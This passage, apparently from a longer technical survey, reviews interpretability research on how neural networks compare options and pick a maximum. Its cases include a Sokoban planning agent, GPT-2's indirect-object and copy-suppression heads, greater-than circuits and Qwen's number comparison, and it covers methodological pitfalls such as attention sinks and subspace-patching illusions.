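To find out whether the path channels drive the agent's behaviour, the team replaced the activations of a whole group of channels and measured how often the network still solved medium levels. They call the replacement a "single-step cache", which probably means activations computed in a single step, without the plan the network had built up over earlier moves.

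| Channels replaced | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random selection matters because losing 59 channels might do more harm than losing 37 simply because there are more. With equal numbers removed, losing path channels still lowers the solve rate about four times as much as losing the others. Taufeeque and colleagues report the drop as a percentage compared with the original network, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original solve rate. The original network solves 76.6% of medium levels, so without any path channels it would solve 19% if the drop is in percentage points and about 32% if it is a share of the original rate.

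The network may still need the other 37 channels, despite the small drop. According to the team's channel list, they include the channels that hold the next move. These channels can recompute their content at every step, so replacing what they stored from earlier steps does little damage.

The team also edited single plans. Editing the activations of box and agent channels changed the agent's move in 88.1% of trials. Interventions on the channels that hold the next move were also highly accurate, but this is less informative because those channels sit directly before the output.

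In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own agent of the same design for 250 million steps. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the agent's future moves from the network's activations at a square. The probes let them draw the agent's plan at each tick, and changing the plan steered the agent. The algorithm they describe, a search from boxes and targets in parallel, agrees with the one found by analyzing the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes on their network were less effective for interventions than the path channels, because a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

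The competition is less well tested than the path channels. The team tested deleting the kernels on a constructed level with two equal routes, and reports no figure for how much the deletion lowers the solve rate in general. They also looked for the same weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds. An automatic method labelled the path channels in those networks by how well they predicted future moves. The method's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 73.7% against the hand-made labels of the main network. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and extension kernels.

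The evidence for inhibition in these four networks is somewhat weaker. The team's appendix reports the pattern in "most" networks and describes the connections between directions as "negative or weaker" than the self-connections. A connection that is weaker but still positive doesn't inhibit anything. The comparison also covers only weights, so it can't show that the competition decides between routes in all five networks.

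### What the strength of a path stands for

In a list of numbers, it is clear which one should win. The competition between routes favours the one with the stronger activation, so the question is what that activation measures. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it resembles a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward an action will bring. Targets create positive activation and walls create negative activation, the kernels spread both along the route, and the direction with the higher activation wins. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

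But a route could also be strong because it connected the box to the target early, or because it arrived in a straight line, which the stronger straight kernels favour. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary levels. Routes grow square by square, so a shorter route usually connects first. An agent that prefers the earliest route therefore appears to prefer the shortest.

The team separated the effect of a route's length from the effect of its arrival time in a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They edited the network's starting state so that both routes were already partly drawn and each needed two more squares to reach the target. Both reached it, but the longer route had the stronger activation, and the network chose it and deleted the shorter one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

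If the activations measured expected reward, they should have favoured the shorter route both times, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. But the six extra pushes would reduce it by only about 0.6, while solving the level adds 10, so training put little pressure on the network to represent length separately from arrival time. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network prefers short routes because of how its plans grow, and that the activations don't encode this preference.

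Arrival time doesn't explain the first result either, since both routes had the same distance left. The team attributes the longer route's win to the straight kernels, which brought it to the target with higher activation. So timing and directness both matter, but the two runs can't show how they trade off. Both runs also use the same level, and the competition has built-in preferences between directions. To check whether directness decided the first result, one could run a mirror image of the level, and a version in which the shorter route arrives in a straight line and the longer one after a turn.

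Activation also fades as a route gets longer, and on a 40 × 40 level the plan stops after 10 to 15 squares. The fading more likely reflects training on 10 × 10 boards, which never required such long routes, than a learned discount on distant rewards. Multiplying the kernels that update the state by 1.2 let routes grow further, and the network then solved the 40 × 40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the same level got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.

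Activation carries some information about quality, because a blocked route loses strength. Bush and colleagues show an agent that first forms a short route, which turns out to be impossible, and then replaces it with a longer one. This is evidence that the network evaluates routes, at least by ruling out bad ones, but not that it ranks two routes that both work. A harder test would use levels in which the quicker route is possible for one box but later blocks another. A network that ranked routes by their value would choose the slower one, while a network that favoured the earliest route would choose the quicker one unless a negative signal arrived in time.

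The network doesn't seem to choose routes purely by quality. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes which route wins in ways unrelated to the best solution. They can't explain this, or how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

The answer affects whether this network should be called a mesa-optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines as an optimizer produced by training. Taufeeque and colleagues present it as the first known agent of this kind. If activation estimates a route's value, the path channels contain something like the explicit objective that the definition requires. If activation mainly reflects how early and how directly a route arrived, the network still generates options, rules out impossible ones and selects among the rest, but its preference for short routes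 is a side effect of how fast they grow. The evidence so far fits this second description better, apart from the penalty for blocked routes.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares recurrent and non-recurrent Sokoban networks that use similar amounts of computation. The best recurrent network had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, which had eight. Plans decoded by probes for the agent's future moves were at first more complete in the four-layer recurrent network than in a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up within a few steps. The probes measure how much of a route is present, which doesn't show whether that route is the strongest.

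## Language-model heads that push down rival answers

At each step, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Its final softmax compares all their logits, but earlier parts of the model can also influence the choice by lowering the logits of some tokens. Interpretability researchers found the best-known examples in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Mutual inhibition in the Sokoban network depended on which direction was stronger, but suppression in a language model can depend on a quite different signal.

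### The repeated name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes a name about 35 times as likely as its rival.

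The team found 26 heads that do most of this computation. They used path patching, which patches only chosen connections so that effects on other parts of the model don't obscure the result. According to the team, the heads together find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

Three "name-mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 produce the answer. From the last position, they attend to the earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. They would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the answer depends on which name they attend to. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

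Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer that attention. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). They attend to the second "John", where earlier heads have stored information that the name is a repeat, and write a signal at the last position, from which the name movers compute their queries. The signal lowers the attention score of "John", so the softmax gives more weight to "Mary".

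The signal has two components, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. To separate them, the team replaced the steering heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Swapping the order of the first two names inverted the position signal, and using unrelated names made the identity signal uninformative.

| Position signal | Token signal | Lead of the right name, in logits |
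|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Unrelated name | 2.45 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.77 |
| Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Unrelated name | −1.96 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The lead is roughly 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 or −1 for an original or inverted position signal, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. With steering signals from a sentence about entirely different people, the model keeps more than two thirds of its lead, so most of the suppression must depend on where the repeated name appeared in the sentence, not on how likely "John" is compared with "Mary".

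A rule that excludes repeated names should fail when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John again, the figure was 0.4%. The rule explains why errors increased, but not why they stayed well below the roughly 50% expected if the model excluded every repeated name and had no other information.

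The 26 heads alone recover 87% of the average lead. But the team also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the two leads differed by up to 3.09. GPT-2 small therefore uses parts that the three-step description omits.

### The same task in two heads

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has two names, then one of them again, and the model must output the other. With six names, there are only 60 possible inputs. A one-layer model with a single head split its probability about equally between the two names, while adding a second head made the model right every time.

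In the two-head model, one head attends about equally to the first two names and raises both of their logits. The other head mainly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. Adding the two heads' outputs cancels the wrong name, since (right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right.

The averages that Adhikari reports suggest how the second head could do this. It puts half of its attention on the last name and almost a quarter on each of the first two. The repeated name is the last name and one of the first two, so it gets about three quarters of the attention and the other name gets one quarter. If the head simply subtracts what it attends to, the repeated name loses about three times as much as its rival. If the first head contributes 1 to each name, the totals are about 0.75 for the right name and 0.25 for the wrong one.

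This simple version can't be exact, because the second head's copying matrix also raises some components. Adhikari also reports that the head's attention to the first two names shifts, on average, towards the one that doesn't recur. A one-layer model can't do that for any particular pair of names, because each key depends only on its own token and position, so the third name can't change the ratio between the weights on the first two. The averages probably hide differences between names.

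Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well. Removing the first layer's influence on the second layer's query almost completely destroyed the model's accuracy. This model is closer to GPT-2 small, where one group of heads changes the queries of another. Both tiny models saw all 60 inputs in every training batch, so their accuracy doesn't show that they would apply the rule to new names.

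### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the logit of the right answer. These "negative name movers" attend to the same name as the name movers. The team guessed that they make the model less confident, since a confident mistake produces a high training loss.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. It found that the head mainly suppresses tokens that earlier layers already predict and that have appeared in the text. The head attends back to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

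Both steps are visible in the weights. For the QK circuit, the team used the direction that represents a predicted token as the query and the tokens of the vocabulary as keys. The predicted token itself scored highest for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For the OV circuit, they calculated how attending to each token changes all the logits. The token's own logit was among the ten that fell most for 84.70% of tokens.

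They then tested how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains by ablating everything else the head does. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with its average. The restricted head changed the model's predictions only 23.1% as much as the baseline did, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of the effect. Limiting only which tokens the head could use left 95.2% of the effect explained, while limiting only what it could write left 81.1%.

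Here suppression does depend on strength. A token that the model predicts more strongly gets a higher attention score, and the head's softmax compares the earlier tokens with one another. The head then lowers the logit of the token with the highest score, whereas winner-take-all would weaken that token's rivals. The head doesn't suppress a new word such as "war" because it isn't in the text. The head also raises the entropy of the model's prediction, while most other heads lower it.

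In the sentence about Mary and John, the leading prediction, "Mary", is the right answer. The negative heads lower it, though not enough to make the model choose "John". This suppression partly explains why the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the missing name movers to the two negative heads. The rest comes mainly from backup heads, which start to copy "Mary" when the name movers are removed.

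McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia, another family of models. They don't explain exactly when copy suppression switches on or how strong it is in a given context, and they don't know why such heads form. Training may favour the heads because they reduce overconfidence or because they correct crude copying by earlier layers.

### Years that come after the start year

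GPT-2 small also lowers the scores of answers that are numerically too small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid ending is any two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of valid endings exceeded that of invalid two-digit endings by 81.7 percentage points on average.

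Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last position to the start year's last two digits, and the ones the team examined write 32 to the last position as if it were the answer. MLPs in the last four layers then use this information. Those in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of endings above 32 and lower the rest. The MLP in layer 11 mostly favours the first 50 years after the start year, and the one in layer 8 affects the output mainly through the later MLPs.

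Hanna and colleagues tested this account by giving the true start year only to the identified heads and MLPs, and giving the rest of the model a sentence that starts in "1701". The difference was still 72.7 points. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6.

No single neuron in the layer-10 MLP can make the comparison, because each neuron has one fixed pattern of effects on the endings and its activation only scales that pattern. A neuron that raises all endings above 50 helps when the war starts in 1745 but hurts when it starts in 1770. The full table of start years against endings is the staircase from the compiled rival-counting program, and producing it requires adding many such patterns together. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of it.

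These MLPs compare each ending with the start year, not with the other endings, and the model doesn't choose the largest one. Its probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because few wars in its training text last longer.

The model also uses this mechanism on other phrases, including price ranges, but sometimes wrongly. If the sentence gives the year in which something ended and asks when it started, the model uses the same heads and MLPs and still favours larger numbers. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where the comparison would help, it always repeats the two digits YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. The MLPs could be looking up which years follow each start year.

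### Another look at the same MLPs

The interpretability company Goodfire revisited the task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a model's MLPs with many simpler units called features. Its transcoder for GPT-2 small has 589,824 features. The team selected the most influential features for a single sentence, about a war that began in 1711, and then measured each feature's effect on every ending for all start years.

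One of the strongest features raises endings above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would raise 62 even after a start year of 90. Another is active only for start years between 6 and 14 and raises endings from about 10 to 30. A third responds only to the start year 11. Another feature raises small endings after small start years, and one raises even-numbered endings after odd start years.

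Such features can add up to what looks like a comparison even if none of them compares much individually. A general preference for late years is right for most start years, and narrow features can correct it where it is wrong. This supports the lookup reading. However, a feature chosen for the year 1711 is bound to look specialised for numbers near 11. The transcoder is also only an approximation, and for several features Goodfire found that the measured effects didn't match the texts that activate them most strongly.

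### Finding the larger of two numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct task in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer open model with 7 billion weights, one worked example and then asked it for the maximum of two numbers. They used 2,000 pairs of two-digit numbers with different first digits.

To test whether the model computes the larger value or its position, the first experiment patched activations from a run on the numbers 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. When the patch took effect, the model answered 3, so it had taken the position of the larger number from the other run and then looked up the number at that position in its own prompt. At this stage, the model computes an argmax.

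In layer 14, a single attention head (head 14) copies the first number to the position of the second. It attends there whatever the number is, so its attention doesn't select anything. The vector at the second position then contains

v₁ · f₁(y₁) + v₂ · f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ encode the size of each number. A neuron that reads v₁ with a positive weight and v₂ with a negative weight receives something close to f₁(y₁) − f₂(y₂), which is a pairwise comparison.

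The MLPs compare the two numbers in two stages. Neurons in layer 14 compare them only within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results, and some respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller. The team counts 12 comparison neurons, six in each layer. Holding these neurons fixed greatly weakened the effect of patching the two numbers' directions, which shows that the comparison depends on them.

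With three numbers, the model repeats the process at each position, checking at the second number whether it exceeds the first and at the third whether it exceeds both earlier ones. For 3, 7 and 2 the results are yes and no, so the answer is the second number. For 3, 7 and 9 both are yes, and the later yes must determine the answer. If both are no, the first number is the largest. Neuron 4 in the AlgZoo network also responds only when a new number exceeds all earlier ones, but that network keeps one running maximum, while the Qwen model copies both earlier numbers to the third position. A long list would require a lot of copying, and the dispersion that Veličković and colleagues observed in Gemma's heads might interfere with it.

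*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives related evidence from probes on seven open models. One kind of probe estimates the size of each number from the model's activations. Comparing the two estimates works badly when the numbers differ by less than a factor of two, and no better than chance when they are within about 15% of each other. Probes trained to read out directly which number is larger generally did better, and much better in four of the models. These models therefore seem to contain the result of a comparison as well as the two numbers. A probe can't show that a model uses that result, so the patching experiments on Qwen are stronger evidence.

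### Comparing quantities with units

Comparison becomes less exact when each number has a unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The right answer depends on the margin, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths in the same unit. For this pair the margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy was high for large margins and fell sharply near zero.

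Near-ties are hard for any noisy comparison, so the drop alone doesn't show which method the model uses. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. One formula used the true margin, and another used only which number is larger and which unit is larger. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

| Formula based on | Variance explained, all pairs | Variance explained, margins within ±0.2 |
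|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Sizes of the number and unit differences | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Thresholds on both differences | 83.6% | 74.9% |

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m gives the same two signs as comparing 130 cm with 1.2 m, because 110 and 130 are both greater than 1.2 and a metre is longer than a centimetre. A model that used only the signs would give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

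The 2.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the margin hardly varies within so narrow a band and couldn't explain much of the variance even in a model that computed it correctly. The 76.3% is more informative. It shows that the model's preferences near the boundary vary a great deal and mostly follow the signs. But the models are still accurate when the number and the unit point in opposite directions, as long as one difference clearly outweighs the other, so the size of the differences must also have some influence. When Sasaki and colleagues altered the activations that represent the two differences, the models' answers shifted in the expected direction.

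### An activation function with built-in inhibition

The neurons described so far add their effects together, and none of them directly silences another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built inhibition into the MLPs of language models to make individual neurons easier to interpret. The usual activation function, GeLU, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron's output depends only on its own input x. The new function, SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

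SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1, the outputs are about 2, 0, 2 and 0. The strong neurons suppress the weak ones in one step, while MAXNET needs repeated updates. The ratio of two neurons' outputs is the ratio of their inputs times the exponential of the difference between the inputs. An input of 4 therefore gives about 80 times the output of an input of 1, compared with about 5 times under GeLU.

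In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs to a standard size, recovered the lost performance.

The normalisation also removes part of the inhibition. The softmax denominator divides every neuron's output by the same number, and the rescaling cancels that division, so the model behaves as if each neuron computed x · exp(x) by itself before the normalisation. Weak neurons stay small next to strong ones, but a pattern spread thinly over many neurons, which SoLU was meant to suppress, returns to full size. The team found evidence that some features survive hidden in such patterns.

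### Fixed rules and competition by value

These mechanisms differ in what they lower and in what triggers the lowering.

| Mechanism | What it lowers | Signal | Depends on rivals' relative strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering heads in GPT-2 small | Attention to the repeated name | Where the name occurred before, and which name it is | No |
| Copy suppression | Logit of a predicted token already in the text | How strongly the model predicts that token | Yes, but it weakens the favourite |
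| Greater-than MLPs | Endings up to the start year | The start year | No, each ending depends only on the start year |
| Number comparison in Qwen | No separate suppression found | The difference between the two encoded numbers | Yes |
| Quantities with units | No separate suppression found | Mainly the signs of the number and unit differences | Only coarsely |
| Softmax linear units | Output of weaker neurons | Each neuron's share of the softmax | Yes, by design |

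Only the number comparison in Qwen clearly shows a language model learning to select the larger of two options by value. The steering heads follow a fixed rule, "not the repeated name", which gives the right answer in one kind of sentence. The greater-than MLPs are an intermediate case because their effect depends on numerical order, but they may store that order as a table. Copy suppression responds to relative strength, but it would make a poor selector because it reduces the lead that a selector needs.

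## Which traces would show that a comparison was learned

In each case so far, someone had already worked out at least part of the mechanism. A researcher studying an unfamiliar network has to decide what to look for, and the known mechanisms leave very different traces.

| Network | Where the score sits | How rivals interact | What happens to the losers | What weights and activations show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
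| Max-of-K transformer | Attention score of each token | Only in the softmax | Keep their scores but get little attention | Scores that rise with the attended number and hardly depend on the last one |
| Mohsenvand's counting layer | Each item's count of larger rivals | Direct comparison of every pair | End with counts above zero | Whole-number counts |
| Compiled rival-counting program | Each item's count of larger rivals | Attention from each item to all larger ones | End with counts above zero | A staircase in the score table |
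| MAXNET | Activity of each item's unit | Repeated mutual inhibition | Fall silent | Equal negative weights between units |
| Trained decision networks | Activity of a group of units | Self-excitation, with inhibition that is often shared | Their group ends at low activity | Two groups in the sorted weights, sometimes two stable states |
| AlgZoo network with 432 weights | Running maximum in two neurons, the rest spread over many | Subtraction of the new number from the maximum | Still cause errors | Opposite signs in five neurons, dense weights elsewhere |
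| Sokoban network | Path-channel activation at the box's square | Inhibition between directions | Start active, then fade | Negative kernels between directions |
| Steering heads in GPT-2 small | No score for strength | None, since the signal is repetition | Get less attention | A signal for the repeated name's position |
| Qwen on two numbers | Two directions at the second number's position | Neurons that respond to the difference | Stay encoded while a flag marks the winner | A single direction that holds the winner's position |

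A search for suppression would miss the networks in the first three rows, which never weaken a loser's score. It would also wrongly flag the steering heads, which suppress something but don't compare strengths. Each trace below therefore needs a known case that passes and a known way it can mislead.

### Sharp attention

A head can put nearly all its attention on one token without having learned a comparison. By the margin law, this happens whenever the top score leads by enough, whatever the score measures. One head in Bau Lab's digit model puts 0.99 of its attention on a largest digit, but many heads that rank nothing also put nearly all their attention on one token.

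The most common of these heads attend to the first token by default. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open language model, puts almost 80% of its attention on a marker for the beginning of the text in a typical prompt. They call such heads attention sinks and find strong sinks in about 80% of the model's heads. They argue that sinks limit how much information positions exchange, so that a small change to one word spreads less. When they removed the marker from the input of Gemma 7B, the attention patterns became much smoother.

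One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The vector it copies from the first token is very short, so attending there adds almost nothing to the output. The head follows an if-else rule and does not rank options. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the copied vector would reveal most attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output.

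Sharp attention can also be misleading in a circuit that does compare its inputs. The Qwen head that copies the first number to the second number's position attends to the first number whatever the two values are, and the MLPs do the comparison later.

A more basic doubt is whether attention weights matter to the output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers that put an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They shuffled the attention weights among the words and found that the prediction hardly changed for many texts, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. One exception was a task that detected diabetes from clinical notes, where shuffling changed the predictions for positive cases a lot, perhaps because a few words strongly indicate the disease.

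*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) argues that these experiments leave too much freedom to settle the question for any particular model. Among other checks, it proposes retraining with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. The classifiers' recurrent layers also mix information between words before the attention layer, which probably explains part of their insensitivity to changes in the attention weights. In a Max-of-K model, the head is the only route from the earlier tokens to the answer. Swapping the weights of the 21 and the 10 in [21, 20, 10, 5] makes the head copy mostly "10", and the model answers wrongly. Shuffling the weights is an easy way to check whether a sharp head matters, but it doesn't show whether the head compares tokens.

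### A score that rises with value

If a head selects the maximum, its scores should increase with the items' values. They do in all the models of Gross and colleagues. In these models, the ordering is strong evidence of learning, because each of the 64 numbers has its own vector, which starts out random, and nothing in the architecture ties the score of 21 to the score of 20. The chance that 64 random scores are in the right order is 1/64!, or about 1 in 10⁸⁹.

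For networks that read real numbers, a score that rises with value can be almost no evidence that a comparison was learned. The transformers of Naim and colleagues turn numbers into vectors in a way that makes the score for a given query a constant times the number, apart from the effect of position. The score therefore rises or falls steadily with value even before training, and it would rise in about half of all random initialisations. In one of their trained models, the largest number got the highest score even though the task required the head to find negative numbers. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy shows whether the pattern was already there before training.

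A score that rises with priority can still put close items in the wrong order. In Mohsenvand's softmax networks, the score rises with priority within each class, but the class offsets reverse the order of some items with nearly equal priority. A plot of average score against priority would hide this, so the plot needs one line per class and closely spaced values. Networks that compute differences directly, without scoring each item, would not show a rising score at all.

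### A score that falls when a rival rises

If a network compares items directly, raising one item's value while another stays fixed should lower some quantity attached to the fixed item. This happens in the handmade two-unit AlgZoo network. On the list (5, 3), its second unit ends at 2, which marks the 5 as larger by 2. Changing the 3 to a 4 makes the unit end at 1, and changing the 3 to a 6 makes it end at 0 and activates the other unit.

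Softmax produces the same effect without any learning. The change in one item's weight when another item's score rises is

∂wᵢ/∂sⱼ = −wᵢ · wⱼ / T

In any softmax, trained or not, raising one item's score lowers every other item's attention. In the Max-of-K example, raising the 20 to 60 takes the 21's attention from 0.775 to practically zero, while the 21's score before the softmax stays the same. To find out whether the trained weights make items interact, a researcher has to measure the scores before the softmax.

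Layer normalisation causes a similar problem, because when one activation grows, the rescaling shrinks the others. A useful control is to raise an activation unrelated to the options. If the item's score falls just as much, normalisation is the likely cause.

The change must also affect only the rival's value. In GPT-2 small, attention to "John" drops when that name appears twice. If an experiment changes the names and their positions together, this drop could look like competition by strength.

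### Losers that start active and fade

In the Sokoban network, two routes for a box are active at first, and then the stronger one switches off the other. This suggests that the routes compete over time. The network must also represent the rejected route at some stage, which a network that recalls a stored answer would not need to do.

Activity can fade for reasons other than competition. A Sokoban route also weakens when it runs into a wall, because negative activation spreads back along the route from the wall. Deleting the connections between the rivals tests whether competition is the cause. When Taufeeque and colleagues did this, both routes stayed active.

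The losing options are often hard to observe because few networks store each option in its own channel. Researchers therefore train probes to read the options from the activations, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* could generally tell which of two numbers was larger. When the models themselves had to name the larger of two numbers written in different notations, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models evidently don't use the internal comparison reliably when they answer.

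Probes can also pick up activations that only correlate with the option. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often an edit could change the agent's move.

| What they edited | Edits that changed the move |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels scored just 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team also included moves where it was. So a low score can come from testing under the wrong conditions as well as from a wrong hypothesis.

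### Settling time that grows as the gap shrinks

Like people, networks with mutual inhibition take longer to choose between close values. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes the well-known findings that people compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2, and 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9. A two-unit MAXNET with an inhibition of 0.3 reproduces this order because its settling time depends on the sum of the two activities divided by their difference.

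| Pair | Sum divided by difference | Steps until one unit is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | 17 | 5 |

The match doesn't show that people use mutual inhibition. Psychologists usually explain the human pattern with a mental number line on a logarithmic scale, where 8 and 9 lie closer together than 1 and 2. An integrator that adds up noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold also takes longer on close pairs. The trace is therefore evidence of a gradual process that depends on relative size, but it doesn't identify which process.

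Computation time can't increase as the gap between values shrinks in an ordinary transformer, which runs a fixed number of layers on every list. The nearest equivalent is an error rate that rises as the gap shrinks, but any noisy method produces that. One could test for the slowdown properly in the Sokoban network by giving the stronger of two routes a lead of a chosen size and counting the ticks until the weaker one switches off. If the competition amplifies differences, the number of ticks should grow with the logarithm of one over the lead.

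### Patching one score so that the winner changes

The tests so far mostly observe a network, while patching changes its internal values. If a network selects the number with the highest score, raising a loser's score should make it win at a predictable point. In a Max-of-K model, the attention score rises by an average of 1.236 from one number to the next. For the list [21, 20, 10, 5], adding less than about 1.236 to the attention score of the 20 should therefore leave the answer at 21, and adding more should change it to 20. A single successful patch is weaker evidence than a correctly predicted threshold, because a large enough edit can force almost any output.

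Hindupur and colleagues patched from a run of Qwen on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, and scored the patch by whether the logit of 3 rose relative to that of 10. If they had measured the logit of 60, a patch that only copied the number 60 would have counted as a success, even if the model had compared nothing.

The team's experiments used only pairs of numbers at least 10 apart, which leaves out the near-ties where a true comparison and a rough heuristic would differ most. The team also claims only that the parts it found are sufficient to change the answer, so the model may have other ways to reach the same result.

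A further problem arises when researchers patch one direction in the activations instead of the whole vector. Suppose that an activation vector varies between inputs along a direction w that no later part of the network uses. Later parts do use another direction, v, perpendicular to w, but the activation along v is the same for every input. Let the two runs differ by δ along w, and patch along d = (w + v)/√2. The patch adds

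d · (d · δw) = (δ/2) · (w + v)

so the activation along v changes by δ/2 and the output moves. Patching the whole vector would change only w, and the output would stay the same. The experiment makes it look as if the network stores the score along d, when the patch has created an effect that never occurs in normal use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and argues that it should be common in MLP layers that lie between two parts of a network that exchange a feature. It describes the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, as less prone to the problem. In the Mary and John task, it finds a single direction that encodes position and supports this with experiments that measure more than the patch's effect on the output.

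Looking for abnormally large activations won't expose the illusion because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, the edit along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two runs. In the example its length is 0.71δ. A better check is to patch the whole vector as well. If a single direction has a larger effect than the whole vector, part of that effect probably doesn't occur in the unpatched network. Passing this check doesn't prove that the direction is the one that stores the variable, because the check only measures the size of the effect.

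The Qwen results hold up fairly well here. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the learned search they used to find the first number's direction can find shortcuts of this kind. But patching the plane spanned by the two number directions had about as much effect as patching the full vector, and they also identified the head and neurons that write and read those directions.

### The recoding test

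The position of the largest value depends only on how the values rank. If a network has learned to compare them, it should pick the same position when the numbers change but their ranking doesn't, for example when [3, 7, 2, 5] becomes [9, 49, 4, 25]. This test doesn't require access to the weights.

Mohsenvand recoded the inputs to networks trained on textbook algorithms and counted how often their answers changed. For tasks that depend on order, he used seven increasing functions, including the cube, the square root, and multiplication by 4. Before counting, he recomputed the true answer to check that the recoding had not altered it. Shortest-path problems depend on sums, so they need a different recoding. He gave each point u a number φ(u) and added φ(u) − φ(v) to the length of the road from u to v. This changes all routes between the same two ends by the same amount, so their ranking stays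 the same.

| Network | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 41 models that receive numbers only through comparisons | 0 of 5,303,808 |
| Network that embeds its numbers, on shortest paths | Up to 636 of 2,048 |
| Network that embeds positions, on depth-first search | Up to 669 of 2,048 |

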